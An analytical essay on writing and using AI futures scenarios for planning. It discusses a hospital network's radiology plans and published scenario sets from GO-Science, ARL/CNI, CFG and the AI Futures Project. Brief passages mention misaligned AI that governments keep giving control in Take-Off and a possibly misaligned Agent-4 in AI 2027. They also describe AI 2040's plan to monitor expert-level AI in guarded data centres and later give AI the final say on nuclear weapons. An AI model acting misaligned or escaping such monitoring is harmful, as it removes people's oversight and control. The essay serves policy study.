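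Displacement is bad for workers who lose their jobs and for a government that collects less income tax, though an employer with a large wage bill may welcome it. Whether developments on the other three axes are good or bad depends much more on who is asked. A more capable diagnostic system helps patients but may not help radiologists. Wide distribution helps hospitals that want cheap software and criminals who want the same software for extortion, but hurts shareholders in the leading AI companies.

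The British government can reasonably count security and cooperation as good and displacement as bad. On those three axes, Augmented Growth beats Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Only Slow Burn does better than Augmented Growth on any of them, with displacement one point lower. Take-Off does no better than any other scenario on any of the three. So adding Augmented Growth balanced the set but also gave it almost a clear winner, which mixing good and bad developments should prevent.

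On the remaining axes, Open Frontier scores highest for distribution, Transformation Economy for adoption and Take-Off for capability. So a minister who cares most about cheap access to AI, or about how quickly hospitals start using it, has a reason to consider scenarios other than Augmented Growth.

GO-Science published an account of how the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own use. The department assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That removed Slow Burn, the only scenario that could match Augmented Growth on security, cooperation and displacement together. Unless the department's later additions changed this, its shorter set had a clearer favourite than the original.

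But the department also made it harder to favour one scenario by examining each for its effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Looking at the same areas each time shows differences that an overall verdict hides. Many people get better access to healthcare and better results from it in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but unemployment stays stable in one and rises to recession levels in the other. Patients who keep their jobs might notice little difference between the two.

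GO-Science asks users which scenario is "best" for the UK or for their own objective, and how their work could bring it about. It also asks whether people in other parts of the world would prefer a different future. These are reasonable questions for a team that wants to choose a goal, and writers can help such a team by writing a deliberately positive scenario. The questions could spoil a stress test if they came before it, because the team would already be attached to one scenario. GO-Science sensibly lists them after the test.

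### How the choice of axes makes a world good or bad

Crossing two axes that both run from bad to good always produces one scenario that is good on both, one that is bad on both, and two that are mixed. The ARL/CNI scenarios roughly follow this pattern. Their axis from limited to anticipative design covers effectiveness and responsibility as well as foresight, so a world at the anticipative end has good design by definition. The adaptation axis also has an end that most people would prefer.

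Democratizing AI is good on both axes. AI works with people safely, medical researchers make rapid progress against several diseases, and the world meets its sustainable development goals by 2030. Divisive AI, which ARL/CNI later renamed Laissez-Faire AI, is a world of "missed opportunities, bad decisions, and fecklessness". In it, the target date for the same goals slips to 2040.

By a rough count, ARL/CNI list a drawback of Democratizing AI in only three of their 17 topics: job losses, new competitors for universities, and worries about a gap between people enhanced by AI and everyone else. They list a gain from Divisive AI in three topics: some research successes at rich institutions, isolated opportunities in teaching, and a chance for libraries to become brokers of trusted content. They also call Divisive AI the "least democratic" of the four scenarios and, for libraries, the "financially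 most challenging".

The other two scenarios are more mixed. In Technocratic AI, a few technology companies control the best research tools and smaller universities can't afford them, but the same companies label fake content reliably and run their data centres on clean energy. In Autonomous AI, research advances very quickly, but there are fewer jobs for junior researchers and library staff. Library staff could reasonably disagree about which of these two they would prefer, but it is hard to imagine anyone preferring Divisive AI to Democratizing AI.

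The question behind the ARL/CNI set makes the favourite even more obvious. The question is how to enable AI's full potential, partly by ensuring data integrity and achieving equitable practices. In Democratizing AI, society has secured data integrity and made significant progress on equity. Readers who accept these goals will find it hard not to prefer that scenario, whatever their instructions.

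A different axis could have helped. ARL/CNI follow a fictional character, Alex Rutherford, who directs a foundation that funds research, through all four scenarios. In Democratizing AI, she privately worries that new guidelines on connecting brains to computers will stop people from finding out what the technology can do. Her worry could have become an axis, from worlds where developers must show that AI is safe before they release it to worlds where they release it first and correct problems later. People could reasonably disagree about which end is better, because requiring proof of safety first prevents more harm to patients but makes them wait longer for useful tools.

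Neither of CFG's two axes, speed and concentration, is good or bad in itself. In *Advanced AI*, the full text of CFG's scenarios, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) show how the slow, decentralised world of the Plateau scenario could turn out well or badly. In the ending called A Bright Winter, AI shares fall sharply and start-ups close, but people have cheap tools and time to get used to them. In Decentralised Mayhem, the industry booms, but hackers attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Readers can't tell from the axes which ending they will prefer, but they can tell easily once they read the endings, so the pair adds more balance across the set of scenarios than within either ending.

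Leaving out a combination can also make a development look better or worse than it is. CFG excluded harmless open-weight models because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because harmless models were unlikely. Powerful open-weight models can therefore appear only alongside large-scale misuse, and a reader who doesn't know about the exclusion could conclude that such models always lead to misuse. A Bright Winter comes fairly close to the excluded combination, but the open models that firms release in it are older or smaller.

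In CFG's Decentralised Mayhem, European governments rely on open-weight models to use AI in public services while protecting sensitive data, but Özcan and colleagues mention this benefit mainly to explain why governments fail to restrict the models in time. A hospital network deciding whether to run an open-weight model on its own computers would learn more from Open Frontier, because it would have to weigh the benefits against the risks, as it would in reality. In that scenario, businesses adapt such models at very little cost and outsiders can examine them more thoroughly, but criminals remove the safeguards and attacks become frequent.

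CFG had good reason to concentrate on misuse, since governments have more to prepare for if models are misused. It could have kept that emphasis and still described the missing world in a paragraph or two, as a variant of another scenario.

### When a mixture misleads

Some futures are mostly bad, and a writer who has to include good news in every scenario may start inventing it. Journalists create a similar false balance when they give a well-supported claim and a fringe one equal time. If a scenario describes a hospital that can't read any scans for a month, adding an unrelated benefit, such as new solar panels, doesn't make it more useful.

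However, a mixed scenario doesn't need equal amounts of good and bad. The writer should look for people who gain from the same causes that hurt others. In Divisive AI, weak controls let companies use AI in ways that harm parts of the population, but they also allow healthcare breakthroughs that benefit a few profitable groups of patients. This gain belongs in the scenario because it shows who would oppose stricter controls. The solar panels have nothing to do with the outage, so the writer can cut them. If the writer finds no related gains, the scenario should stay one-sided.

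Take-Off is harder to defend as a mixed scenario. Nobody would accept the danger from its misaligned AI in return for some new drugs. A table that listed each gain and loss in its own row could easily lead readers to think that they roughly cancelled out.

The gains are still worth including because they help explain the danger and so make the scenario more plausible, though no more attractive. If AI had brought governments and companies no benefits, readers would wonder why they kept giving it more control.

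Mixing good and bad developments therefore fails at its original purpose here, because readers will still rightly treat Take-Off as the worst scenario. The writers can at least say plainly that one development outweighs the rest, and draw attention to the years before it, when the gains are arriving and people still have decisions to make.

### A mixed version of Automated Wards

The hospital network's first draft of Automated Wards included only bad developments. In it, AI issued scan results without a clinician's signature, hospitals across the country dismissed staff, and the few remaining suppliers raised their prices. The network can keep all three outcomes and rewrite the scenario by asking who would gain from each.

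In the new version, AI reads most scans within an hour, including at night and in small towns where hospitals could never hire enough radiologists. Hospitals lay off most of their medical secretaries and many of the radiographers who used to report on scans. They keep most of the radiographers who position patients and operate the scanners, and pay more for experienced people who can check an AI system's work. Two suppliers dominate the market. Because no clinician signs the reports, courts hold the suppliers responsible for mistakes.

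Some of these details have a basis in GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, in which it expects jobs with a large physical or face-to-face part to hold up fairly well. Employers still want experienced experts but hire far fewer beginners, and only half of the workers replaced by AI find new work.

| Group | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Results within an hour, even in small towns | Fewer people to explain a result, and long delays if a system fails |
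| Staff | Higher pay for experienced people who can check AI | Many redundancies and few openings for beginners |
| Suppliers | Two companies share a large market | Liability for mistakes, and smaller rivals close |
| Taxpayers | Cheaper scans at first | Higher prices later, less income tax and more spending on benefits |

Every entry follows from AI acting alone, from the small number of suppliers or from the job losses, so none was added just for balance. The rows are not equally important, since a patient who misses a cancer diagnosis during an outage loses far more than another gains from a quick result. The network should estimate roughly how many people each row affects wherever it can.

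Open Tools also needs a mix of good and bad developments. Clinicians still sign every report, so patients wait longer than they do in Automated Wards. Taxpayers pay for the software as well as nearly all the existing staff, and some small suppliers go bankrupt and leave hospitals with systems that nobody maintains. Patients might now prefer Automated Wards while staff prefer Open Tools, so the board no longer has an obvious scenario to aim for.

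The rewrite also affects the decision about fifty extra radiographers. If hospitals everywhere stop hiring beginners, people who can check AI's work will become scarce, and the network could employ some of the fifty to do that. Suppose this cuts the money wasted on unneeded training from £12 million to £9 million, while the possible saving stays at £3 million. The plan would then break even at a 25 per cent chance, rather than a 20 per cent chance, that the network doesn't need them for their original work, because 0.75 × 3 = 0.25 × 9. The board had worried that its highest estimate of that chance might rise from 20 to 25 per cent once it allowed for AI making clinicians faster. That rise would have counted against the training plan under the one-sided draft, but the plan still breaks even under the mixed one.

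## Describing conditions and leaving out the organisation's own response

The rewritten Automated Wards scenario describes what hospitals across the country do, but not how many radiographers this network trains or which contract it signs. Suppose a writer added the hopeful detail that the network can still read scans when the supplier's system fails, because it kept a team that can do so without AI. The board could no longer use the scenario to decide whether to pay for that team.

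### Surroundings and actions

The rule depends on separating an organisation's surroundings, which it cannot control, from the actions it chooses. The social scientist Fred Emery divided the relations between an organisation and its surroundings into four links, which *Toward A Normative Theory of Normative Marketing Theory* (2012) uses to explain how firms adapt. For the hospital network, they might look like this:

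| Link | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Within the surroundings | One AI supplier buys another | Scenario writers |
| From the surroundings to the organisation | The network's software bill doubles | Scenario writers |
| Within the organisation | The network trains fifty radiographers | Planning team |
| From the organisation to the surroundings | The network's orders keep a small supplier in business | Planning team |

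Writers can therefore include what happens to the organisation, as long as they leave out how it responds. In the Shell example from Abdelwahed and colleagues, both drivers, the oil cartel's unity and a regional war, were outside the company's control. But a story counted as relevant only if it also changed something Shell cared about, namely an importer's ability to buy oil. Similarly, a story about a merger between two AI suppliers would be of little use to the hospital network if the merger changed nothing for hospitals.

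The conditions outside a user's control depend on who the user is. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the example of a city that cannot control the wholesale price of electricity but might control subsidies for solar panels. In scenarios about driverless cars, a government has a lot of control if it is willing to regulate, while insurance companies may have little.

Mixing conditions and responses also makes scenarios hard to compare. Suppose an outage of the scan-reading system would delay this many scans:

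| | Short outage | Month-long outage |
|---|---|---|
| No backup team | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Backup team | 200 | 1,000 |

A backup team would prevent 800 delayed scans in the short outage and 5,000 in the month-long one. But if the writers gave the network a backup team only in the scenario with the month-long outage, both scenarios would have 1,000 delayed scans. The board might conclude that the length of an outage hardly matters and that a backup team isn't worth the money. If the writers leave the response out of both scenarios, the planning team can work out the delays for each outage with and without a backup team.

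### UK policy in the GO-Science scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) left new British regulations out of its 2023 scenarios, which let policymakers try several policies in the same world and see which ones reduced the harm. It also kept its questions and advice apart from the events. In AI on a Knife Edge, for example, a company launches a system that may be artificial general intelligence, and evaluators aren't sure they can trust their tests. GO-Science asks how people could pause a system they had come to depend on. Its recommendation that developers prepare ways to recall and contain their models appears only in a separate list of policy considerations, so a reader can reject that advice and still use the scenario.

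Other governments do act in these scenarios. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, other countries change their regulations, and some British industries call for the UK to do the same. The scenario leaves the British government's response to the reader. In Take-Off, from the 2026 GO-Science set, the leading American AI companies merge into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector. These decisions count as conditions because Britain has to accept them.

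But the scenarios do include some British decisions. The 2023 set assumes low or medium-low public sector use of frontier AI in all five scenarios. There are good reasons for this, such as strong trade unions and caution about unsafe systems, but the government also decides how quickly its own departments adopt AI. A department that wants to test a plan for rapid adoption has to replace this assumption first.

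Augmented Growth contains a clearer exception. There, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on international safety standards. The UK belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so its government must have agreed too. A British official therefore can't use this scenario to decide whether the UK should join such an agreement. GO-Science could fix this by having the other countries agree on the standards and leaving the UK's decision open.

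### Questions and answers in the ARL/CNI scenarios

Each ARL/CNI scenario narrative ends with three strategic questions. One question, about how to position research and knowledge for learning, appears in all four scenarios. The other eight include how a library could stay relevant when AI leads research, and which model of data management would suit libraries in a world full of biased data. Questions like these leave the organisation's response out of the scenario and prompt readers to work it out themselves.

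However, ARL/CNI sometimes answer their own questions elsewhere. For Democratizing AI, they ask how libraries can preserve cultural memory when everything is changing so fast, but their table of end states describes cultural memory in that scenario as "readily maintained, preserved, accessible". A library that used the scenario to test its preservation plan would find that preservation had already succeeded, and it couldn't tell whether its own plan had contributed.

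The stories about Alex Rutherford, the fictional research funder, have the same problem. After the Technocratic AI scenario, ARL/CNI ask how universities could create incubators of innovation. In the story that follows, Alex thinks this means removing the barriers that keep resources in a few hands. After the Autonomous AI scenario, they ask about the library's role in open science, and Alex and her AI codirector then lead the transformation of libraries into "dynamic hubs of open science". Alex works for a foundation, so a library could treat her grants as an outside condition, but it is harder to treat her decisions about what libraries are for that way.

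Whether the descriptions of libraries break the rule depends on who is reading. In Divisive AI, many libraries move their efforts towards teaching. For a single university library this is a condition, since it can't control what hundreds of others do, and a useful one, because it affects which partners and services will be available. But ARL is an association of research libraries, and it might want to influence that choice. ARL/CNI meant the scenarios for both kinds of user, so they can't resolve the problem by considering only one.

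Some entries are conditions for either user. In Divisive AI, for instance, financial crises in higher education and the public sector greatly reduce the number of library staff. Others are responses. In Autonomous AI, for example, the remaining staff are retrained to work effectively with AI. ARL/CNI therefore break the rule in places, but most of each scenario is still usable. A library could cross out the entries that describe its own choices, keep those about money, technology and other institutions, and answer the strategic questions before reading Alex's story.

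### Adding policy as a separate layer

Climate researchers separate conditions from policy more systematically. Their five shared socioeconomic pathways describe how population, education, economic growth and technology could develop this century without new climate policy. Modellers estimate the greenhouse gas emissions in each pathway, then add policies, such as a price on carbon, and work out what it would take to keep warming below a chosen limit. They can compare how difficult the same limit is to meet in a pathway where countries cooperate and in one where they are rivals.

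This goes further than an ordinary stress test, because the policy can change part of the scenario used to test it. A carbon price is supposed to lower emissions, so testing it with emissions held fixed would be pointless. Modellers can instead keep the broad assumptions about population and education and recalculate emissions.

AI scenario writers could copy this approach. They could keep the technical limits and the rivalry between the US and China as a base, then add a British, European or American policy and revise whatever it would change. They have no equivalent of a climate model to calculate those changes, so people would have to argue about them. Keeping the base separate from the policy would still show which disagreements were about the world and which were about the policy.

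The climate approach doesn't settle how much control an organisation has over the conditions in a scenario. *The Scenario Culture* makes this point about the Representative Concentration Pathways, an older set of climate pathways that includes RCP8.5. The world's governments together have significant control over emissions, a single national government has some, and a business has little or none. A business can therefore treat an emissions pathway as a condition, but for the world's governments as a group, it is largely the result of their own decisions.

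### Users who shape the outcome

The rule works best for an organisation with little influence on its surroundings, like the hospital network. A leading AI company has a great deal of influence. In the Decentralised Mayhem ending by CFG, the fictional company FrontierAI bets on an enormous training run, and its rival OmniAI releases the weights of a powerful model. If either company left out its own actions, little of the story would remain.

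However, the companies can separate their decisions from the results. FrontierAI decides whether to start the training run, but it can't control whether the run will work. OmniAI decides whether to release its model and which safeguards to add, but it can't control whether outsiders will break them. A scenario for OmniAI could therefore describe how quickly rivals copy new methods and how skilled outside groups are at removing safeguards, and leave the release decision to the company.

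Large users face another difficulty when they interpret the results of a stress test. Suppose a powerful government is considering a licensing scheme for the most capable AI models. The scheme would cost 1 unit whatever happened:

| | Loss in a mild world | Loss in a severe world |
|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 2 | 10 |
| Licensing | 3 | 11 |

Licensing does worse in both worlds, so a government relying on a stress test would reject it. But suppose licensing also reduced the chance of the severe world from 40 to 20 per cent. The expected loss would then be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 without licensing and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 11 = 4.6 with it, so the government should adopt the scheme.

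With these numbers, licensing lowers the expected loss if it cuts the chance of the severe world by more than 12.5 percentage points, because licensing adds 1 unit of loss and the severe world is 8 units worse than the mild one (0.125 × 8 = 1). If a small country's licensing scheme had no effect on which world came about, it would add 1 to the expected loss. So a policy that fails a stress test may still be a good policy, but only for a user with enough influence over which world comes about.

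The British government is somewhere between these cases. In its 2023 report, GO-Science warned against overstating any single government's influence, but also against assuming that nothing a government does matters. For 2026, GO-Science asks users whether their proposal makes certain scenarios, or parts of them, more likely. The stress test leaves out this effect. A team doesn't need a precise probability to answer the question, since the team only has to judge whether the effect could plausibly be large enough to change the decision.

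### Worlds in which nobody responds

Leaving out the user's response can also make a scenario less believable. The Government Office for Science admitted in its 2023 report that it was "implausible" for the UK government to do nothing to steer AI before 2030. This seems to conflict with its principle that the scenarios should be plausible. The best way to reconcile the two is to read each scenario as describing what would happen if the UK added nothing to its present policies.

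The research company Thinks ran workshops for GO-Science with 32 members of the public in three locations, and told them that the scenarios concentrated on risks that could arise without new AI regulation. The participants found the AI Wild West scenario somewhat plausible if the government failed to regulate AI well, but this does not show how likely they thought that failure was. GO-Science also had to add laws and regulations to one of the factors the participants ranked, because its original uncertainties would have given them no chance to discuss regulation in that exercise. The scenarios left out any new response from government and regulators, whom the participants mostly held responsible for keeping AI safe.

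Government inaction becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. In the Transformation Economy scenario of the 2026 set, large-scale job losses begin in 2029, and by 2030 there are mass protests and AI has become the decisive political issue. A government could easily spend that first year arguing about what to do. But GO-Science also describes an outlook to 2040, in which unemployment keeps rising "without intervention". Ten years of high unemployment without any new policy would be very hard to believe, especially if voters cared more about AI than about anything else. The outlook is useful as a warning, but a department shouldn't use it to test a plan for 2040.

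GO-Science recognises part of this problem in its list of limitations, where it writes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention. It left such intervention out of scope. If people lose trust in AI after an accident and the government restricts it, adoption falls and job losses may fall too. If the government stays passive, companies may keep using AI despite protests. Holding the government's response fixed therefore also limits which levels of adoption the writers can explain.

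Leaving existing policy unchanged also affects how a scenario turns out. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints stop Britain from building enough computing capacity, so it relies on European cloud computing and profits go abroad. The planning constraints persist partly because the government has not changed its planning rules. Welfare spending also rises as people lose their jobs, because existing benefit rules still apply. Anyone who treats these scenarios as a neutral baseline could blame AI for harm that comes partly from Britain's existing rules.

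Writers also have to decide what counts as existing policy. A medical regulator may already have the power to approve AI systems that issue scan results without a clinician's signature. If it approves one in 2029, it is making a new decision under an existing power, so a scenario "without new policy" could either include the approval or leave it out. The hospital network needs to know which the writers chose, because its training plan depends on it.

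### Narrower ways to apply the rule

One remedy is to name the scenario's user and exclude only that user's actions. When the hospital network borrows a scenario from GO-Science, it should put British policy back in. For Transformation Economy, it could write one version in which the government pays for displaced workers to retrain and one in which the government does not. Both are outside the network's control and would affect how many people apply for its jobs. A health ministry using the same scenario would leave the retraining decision open.

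Writers can then model how everyone else reacts by asking what governments, competitors, courts and voters would do once the trouble started, as in the incentive test for plausibility. In CFG's Decentralised Mayhem, after a wave of automated hacking, NATO sets up round-the-clock coordination of its cyber defence, and the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of computation). Companies that sell closed models profit by offering protection. These reactions make the scenario more believable for a European hospital without deciding how the hospital itself responds.

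For a European official, though, the same ending includes too much of Europe's own response. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, into a police force with emergency powers, so the official can't use the ending to decide whether to create one. Even the earlier part of the story includes a decision by European governments not to restrict open-weight models.

Writing branches at decision points would solve this. CFG could stop the story in late 2027, when OmniAI has released its model and campaigners are calling for regulation. The official would have to choose whether to impose restrictions, knowing what governments know at that point, and a separate branch would follow each choice. The published Plateau scenario branches instead at the result of FrontierAI's training run, a condition the official cannot choose. The two endings of *AI 2027* follow from a decision about whether OpenBrain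 should slow down after finding signs that its model is misaligned, so they suit a reader who could influence that decision.

Branches multiply quickly. Three yes-or-no decisions in each of four scenarios would produce 4 × 2³ = 32 endings, which would undo the work of reducing hundreds of combinations to a few. Branches are worth writing for one or two decisions that would change the conditions for everybody. The planning team can handle the remaining decisions when it tests its plans against the finished scenarios.

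None of these remedies suits scenarios written to recommend a course of action, which have to include the response.

### Three sentences from the hospital scenarios

Recommendations often get into a scenario without anybody noticing, because a writer who knows what the organisation ought to do tends to reward it in the story. Suppose the first drafts of the hospital network's scenarios contained the sentences on the left:

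| Scenario | Recommendation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Wards | "The network should sign a contract with a second supplier in case the first one fails." | "In 2030 one of the two big suppliers has an outage that lasts a month. The other accepts no new customers until it is over." |
| Automated Wards | "Hospitals need to train more people who can check AI's work." | "By 2031, hospitals take nine months on average to hire somebody who can check AI scan reports." |
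| Open Tools | "The network wisely chose a short contract and now benefits from lower prices." | "Software prices halve between 2028 and 2031. Suppliers charge customers heavily for leaving long contracts early." |

The first sentence is easy to spot because it contains the word "should". The second is an instruction to the board to spend money on training, worded as a description of what hospitals need. The third contains no instruction, but it presents the network's decision as already made, which would be just as much of a problem without the praise in "wisely".

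A writer can catch all three by asking whether the network could do the opposite without making the sentence false or ignoring its advice. The network could sign a long contract in a scenario that says prices are falling, but not in one that says it has already chosen a short contract. The new versions also give the planning team something to calculate, such as how many scans the network would miss in a month or how much it would pay to leave its contract.

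Writers can still favour one answer by choosing conditions that support it. If all four scenarios included a month-long outage, a second supplier would look like a good idea in every one. In Open Tools, where many suppliers compete and clinicians still read the scans, hospitals might replace a failed system within a day. A second contract would then be a waste of money, and the board should see at least one scenario where this is the case.

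## Writing a scenario that is meant to recommend

Once the hospital network has tested its plans, the board may decide it wants a team that can read scans without AI, whichever scenario comes closest to the truth. The board then needs to know what to do, and by when, to have that team in 2031. A scenario that shows this has to include the network's own response, which an exploratory scenario leaves out.

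Prescriptive scenarios suit an organisation that has chosen a goal or wants to persuade others to adopt one. They are less useful for choosing between goals, because the writers have already picked one.

### Working back from an end state

Planners often write prescriptive scenarios by backcasting. They choose an end state, ask what would have to be in place just before it, and repeat the question until they reach the present. An energy planner might start from a year with no net greenhouse gas emissions and work out when the last coal plants would have to close.

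In the hospital network's estimates, a month-long outage delayed 6,000 scans without a backup team and 1,000 with one, so the team has to read 5,000 scans in a month. If the board wants the team ready by January 2031, the steps might look like this, starting from the end:

| Date | What has to happen | Check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | Ten people can read 5,000 scans in a month | Each would have to read 25 a day for 20 days |
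| During 2030 | They practise on real scans without AI | Some patients wait longer for results |
| January 2028 | Twelve people start a two-year course, and two drop out | The course needs twelve free places |
| Before the network signs its AI contract | The supplier lets the network read some scans itself | A supplier that charges per scan will want something in return |

For each step, the board checks whether there is enough time, whether the means exist, and whether the people who must act have a reason to. It finds that the contract is the most urgent step. If the board had planned forward from the present, it might have begun with the training course and signed a contract that sent every scan to the AI system, leaving the team with nothing to practise on.

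Working backwards produces a list of necessary steps, but it doesn't show whether anybody will take them or what else will happen in the meantime. For example, another hospital could hire the ten newly trained people in 2030. Writers are more likely to notice such problems if they then tell the same story forwards.

### Keeping predictions and recommendations apart

The AI Futures Project has published one scenario of each kind. It presented *AI 2027* as a forecast that was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They reject this practice and hope their scenario does not come true.

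They are right to keep forecasts and recommendations apart. If a scenario has China signing a treaty in 2028, readers need to know whether the writers expect the treaty or only want it, because a company might prepare for a treaty the writers expect, while a campaigner might work to bring about one they only want. Mixing the two also makes a scenario hard to criticise, because its writers can call the treaty a recommendation if it isn't signed and a forecast if somebody objects to it.

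The disclaimer fits the Race ending of *AI 2027* better than the Slowdown ending. The team wasn't aiming for any particular outcome when it wrote Race. When it wrote Slowdown, it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, and found this harder than writing Race. Because the team chose the outcome first, Slowdown is better evidence of how things could still go well than of how they will probably go, but that doesn't make it a recommendation.

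### Testing a proposal by writing it out

The team then decided to write a prescriptive scenario, and explained why in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It argues that many AI policies turn out not to work when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story has already acted in their own best interests.

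Some proposals turn out to be little more than slogans. To depict "democratic, multinational development" of AGI, a writer would have to decide which countries vote and what they vote on. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining programmes have helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do the jobs that people retrain for.

A proposal may also stop too early. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, but a president who adopted that goal still wouldn't know what to do after reaching it. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could attack Chinese AI projects, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy faster growth until China caught up.

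Other proposals assume that people will ignore their own interests, for example that countries will sign a treaty and none will look for a way to cheat. Writers can look for such assumptions by asking, for instance, what would happen if the head of an AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

The team found an inconsistency in its own plan this way. It wanted the US and China to pause AI development before either had a system that could write software better than any human. But each country would need to check that the other had paused, and much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The team therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed which policies it wanted governments to adopt now. This is good evidence that the method can improve a plan, though an arms-control negotiator would probably have raised verification at the start.

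A policy may also fail to address the main problem. The post's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it would help little with this decision.

That example is less convincing because the result depends on the scenario. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write one in which the courts still work and liability prevents a lot of harm. The AI Futures Project accepts this and suggests asking how far the writers had to distort their main scenario before the policy made a difference. It also distinguishes scenario scrutiny, which strengthens a single plan, from scenario planning. A plan that survives scrutiny therefore still needs an ordinary stress test.

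The post concedes several costs:

- Readers may argue about details that don't matter, because a story can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy policymakers.
- Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped.
- They may also become too attached to one future, which the team thinks is perhaps the biggest risk.

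The team also doesn't claim that a plausible success story is enough to justify a policy. It compares the story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should require a blueprint, but shouldn't hire the firm just because it has one.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published the resulting prescriptive scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the US and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI companies would have fully automated their own research, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

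In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained the principles behind the deal. One is to gain time by preventing AI systems from improving themselves at a runaway pace. Another is to make companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and see what values the models have. A third is to spread AI widely and let other companies and countries catch up, so that a few people don't control all the most capable systems.

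The fourth principle is to keep the arrangement reversible. Computing power keeps growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed after several years, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much. The team therefore wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes how the deal would work. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would control new supplies and trace existing chips through sales records. They would move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's inspectors could visit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is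 one reason the plan can't last much longer than a decade.

The two countries raise the permitted level of AI together in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade when AI matches the best human experts. Over the next few years, these systems do most of the research on aligning more capable ones. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of everyday policy.

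The story isn't entirely cheerful. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. A "citizens' dividend" makes Americans rich, but Kokotajlo expects the social changes to be "bewildering and scary".

### What the plan takes for granted

The AI Futures Project labels Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments adopt the plan, but it also predicts what would happen if they did, so much of the scenario is a conditional forecast. A critic disputes that forecast by arguing that dangerous research would continue despite the deal, but not by arguing that no president would sign it.

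Several assumptions carry the story. Most of the reasons in this table come from Astral Codex Ten:

| Assumption | Reason given | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders make good decisions | None, because the writers simply assume it | The US never offers a deal, or later abandons it |
| China agrees | It shares some of the same fears and is losing the race | The US has to race or slow down alone |
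| Few chips stay hidden | Few factories make them, and most are in enormous data centres | A secret project could get ahead |
| People can control expert-level AI | Guarded data centres, with other AI systems and people monitoring it | The pause has to come at a lower level |
| Expert-level AI can help to solve alignment within about a decade | Billions of copies can work on it | The pause has to last longer |

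Kokotajlo himself is unsure about alignment. He told Rodriguez and Cox that humans working alone probably could not solve it in a decade. He thinks a huge number of fast, human-level AI researchers could plausibly solve it in a few years, if they were aligned themselves. The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if the research fails, but a longer pause gives a secret project more time and the deal more chances to collapse.

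The team doesn't expect the plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports lower estimates from individual authors, between 3 and 15 per cent, perhaps because they were estimating something narrower. He adds that, in their analysis, the agreement has roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of a deal were 10 per cent, which is within both ranges, the chance of a deal that stayed in good condition for ten years would be about 5 per cent (0.10 × 0.52). Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A.

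How much each of these figures matters depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to campaign for Plan A needs to know how likely governments are to adopt it. A president deciding whether to adopt it controls part of that probability, and needs to know how likely the plan is to work once adopted and what would happen otherwise. So a small chance of adoption is not in itself a reason for a president to reject the plan.

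### The critics and the replies

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. When Semafor asked whether a more optimistic message would sell better, Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn the work into a more compelling plan.

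Friedman's objection is partly right. If the reader is the American president, the writers may reasonably assume that the president follows their advice, because the scenario is meant to show what would happen next. But a president who took office in 2029 would have to leave by January 2037, with the pause still in force. The plan also needs good decisions from later presidents, Congress and voters. The president who signs the deal can't make these for them, so the writers should predict those decisions as carefully as they predict China's behaviour.

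One reader of the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gave an example of what such a prediction might include. If voters feared AI and were angry with the companies, candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution, and one might propose that the government take over the companies. The reader complained that the plan has no branch in which this happens, even though politicians would have strong reasons to do it.

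Critics also questioned how China would behave. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one participant objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor. A deal might make Chinese citizens richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would make the decision. Another participant answered that losing the race to the US would be even more dangerous for them. That explains why they might sign, but not why they would keep complying if they later found a way to catch up.

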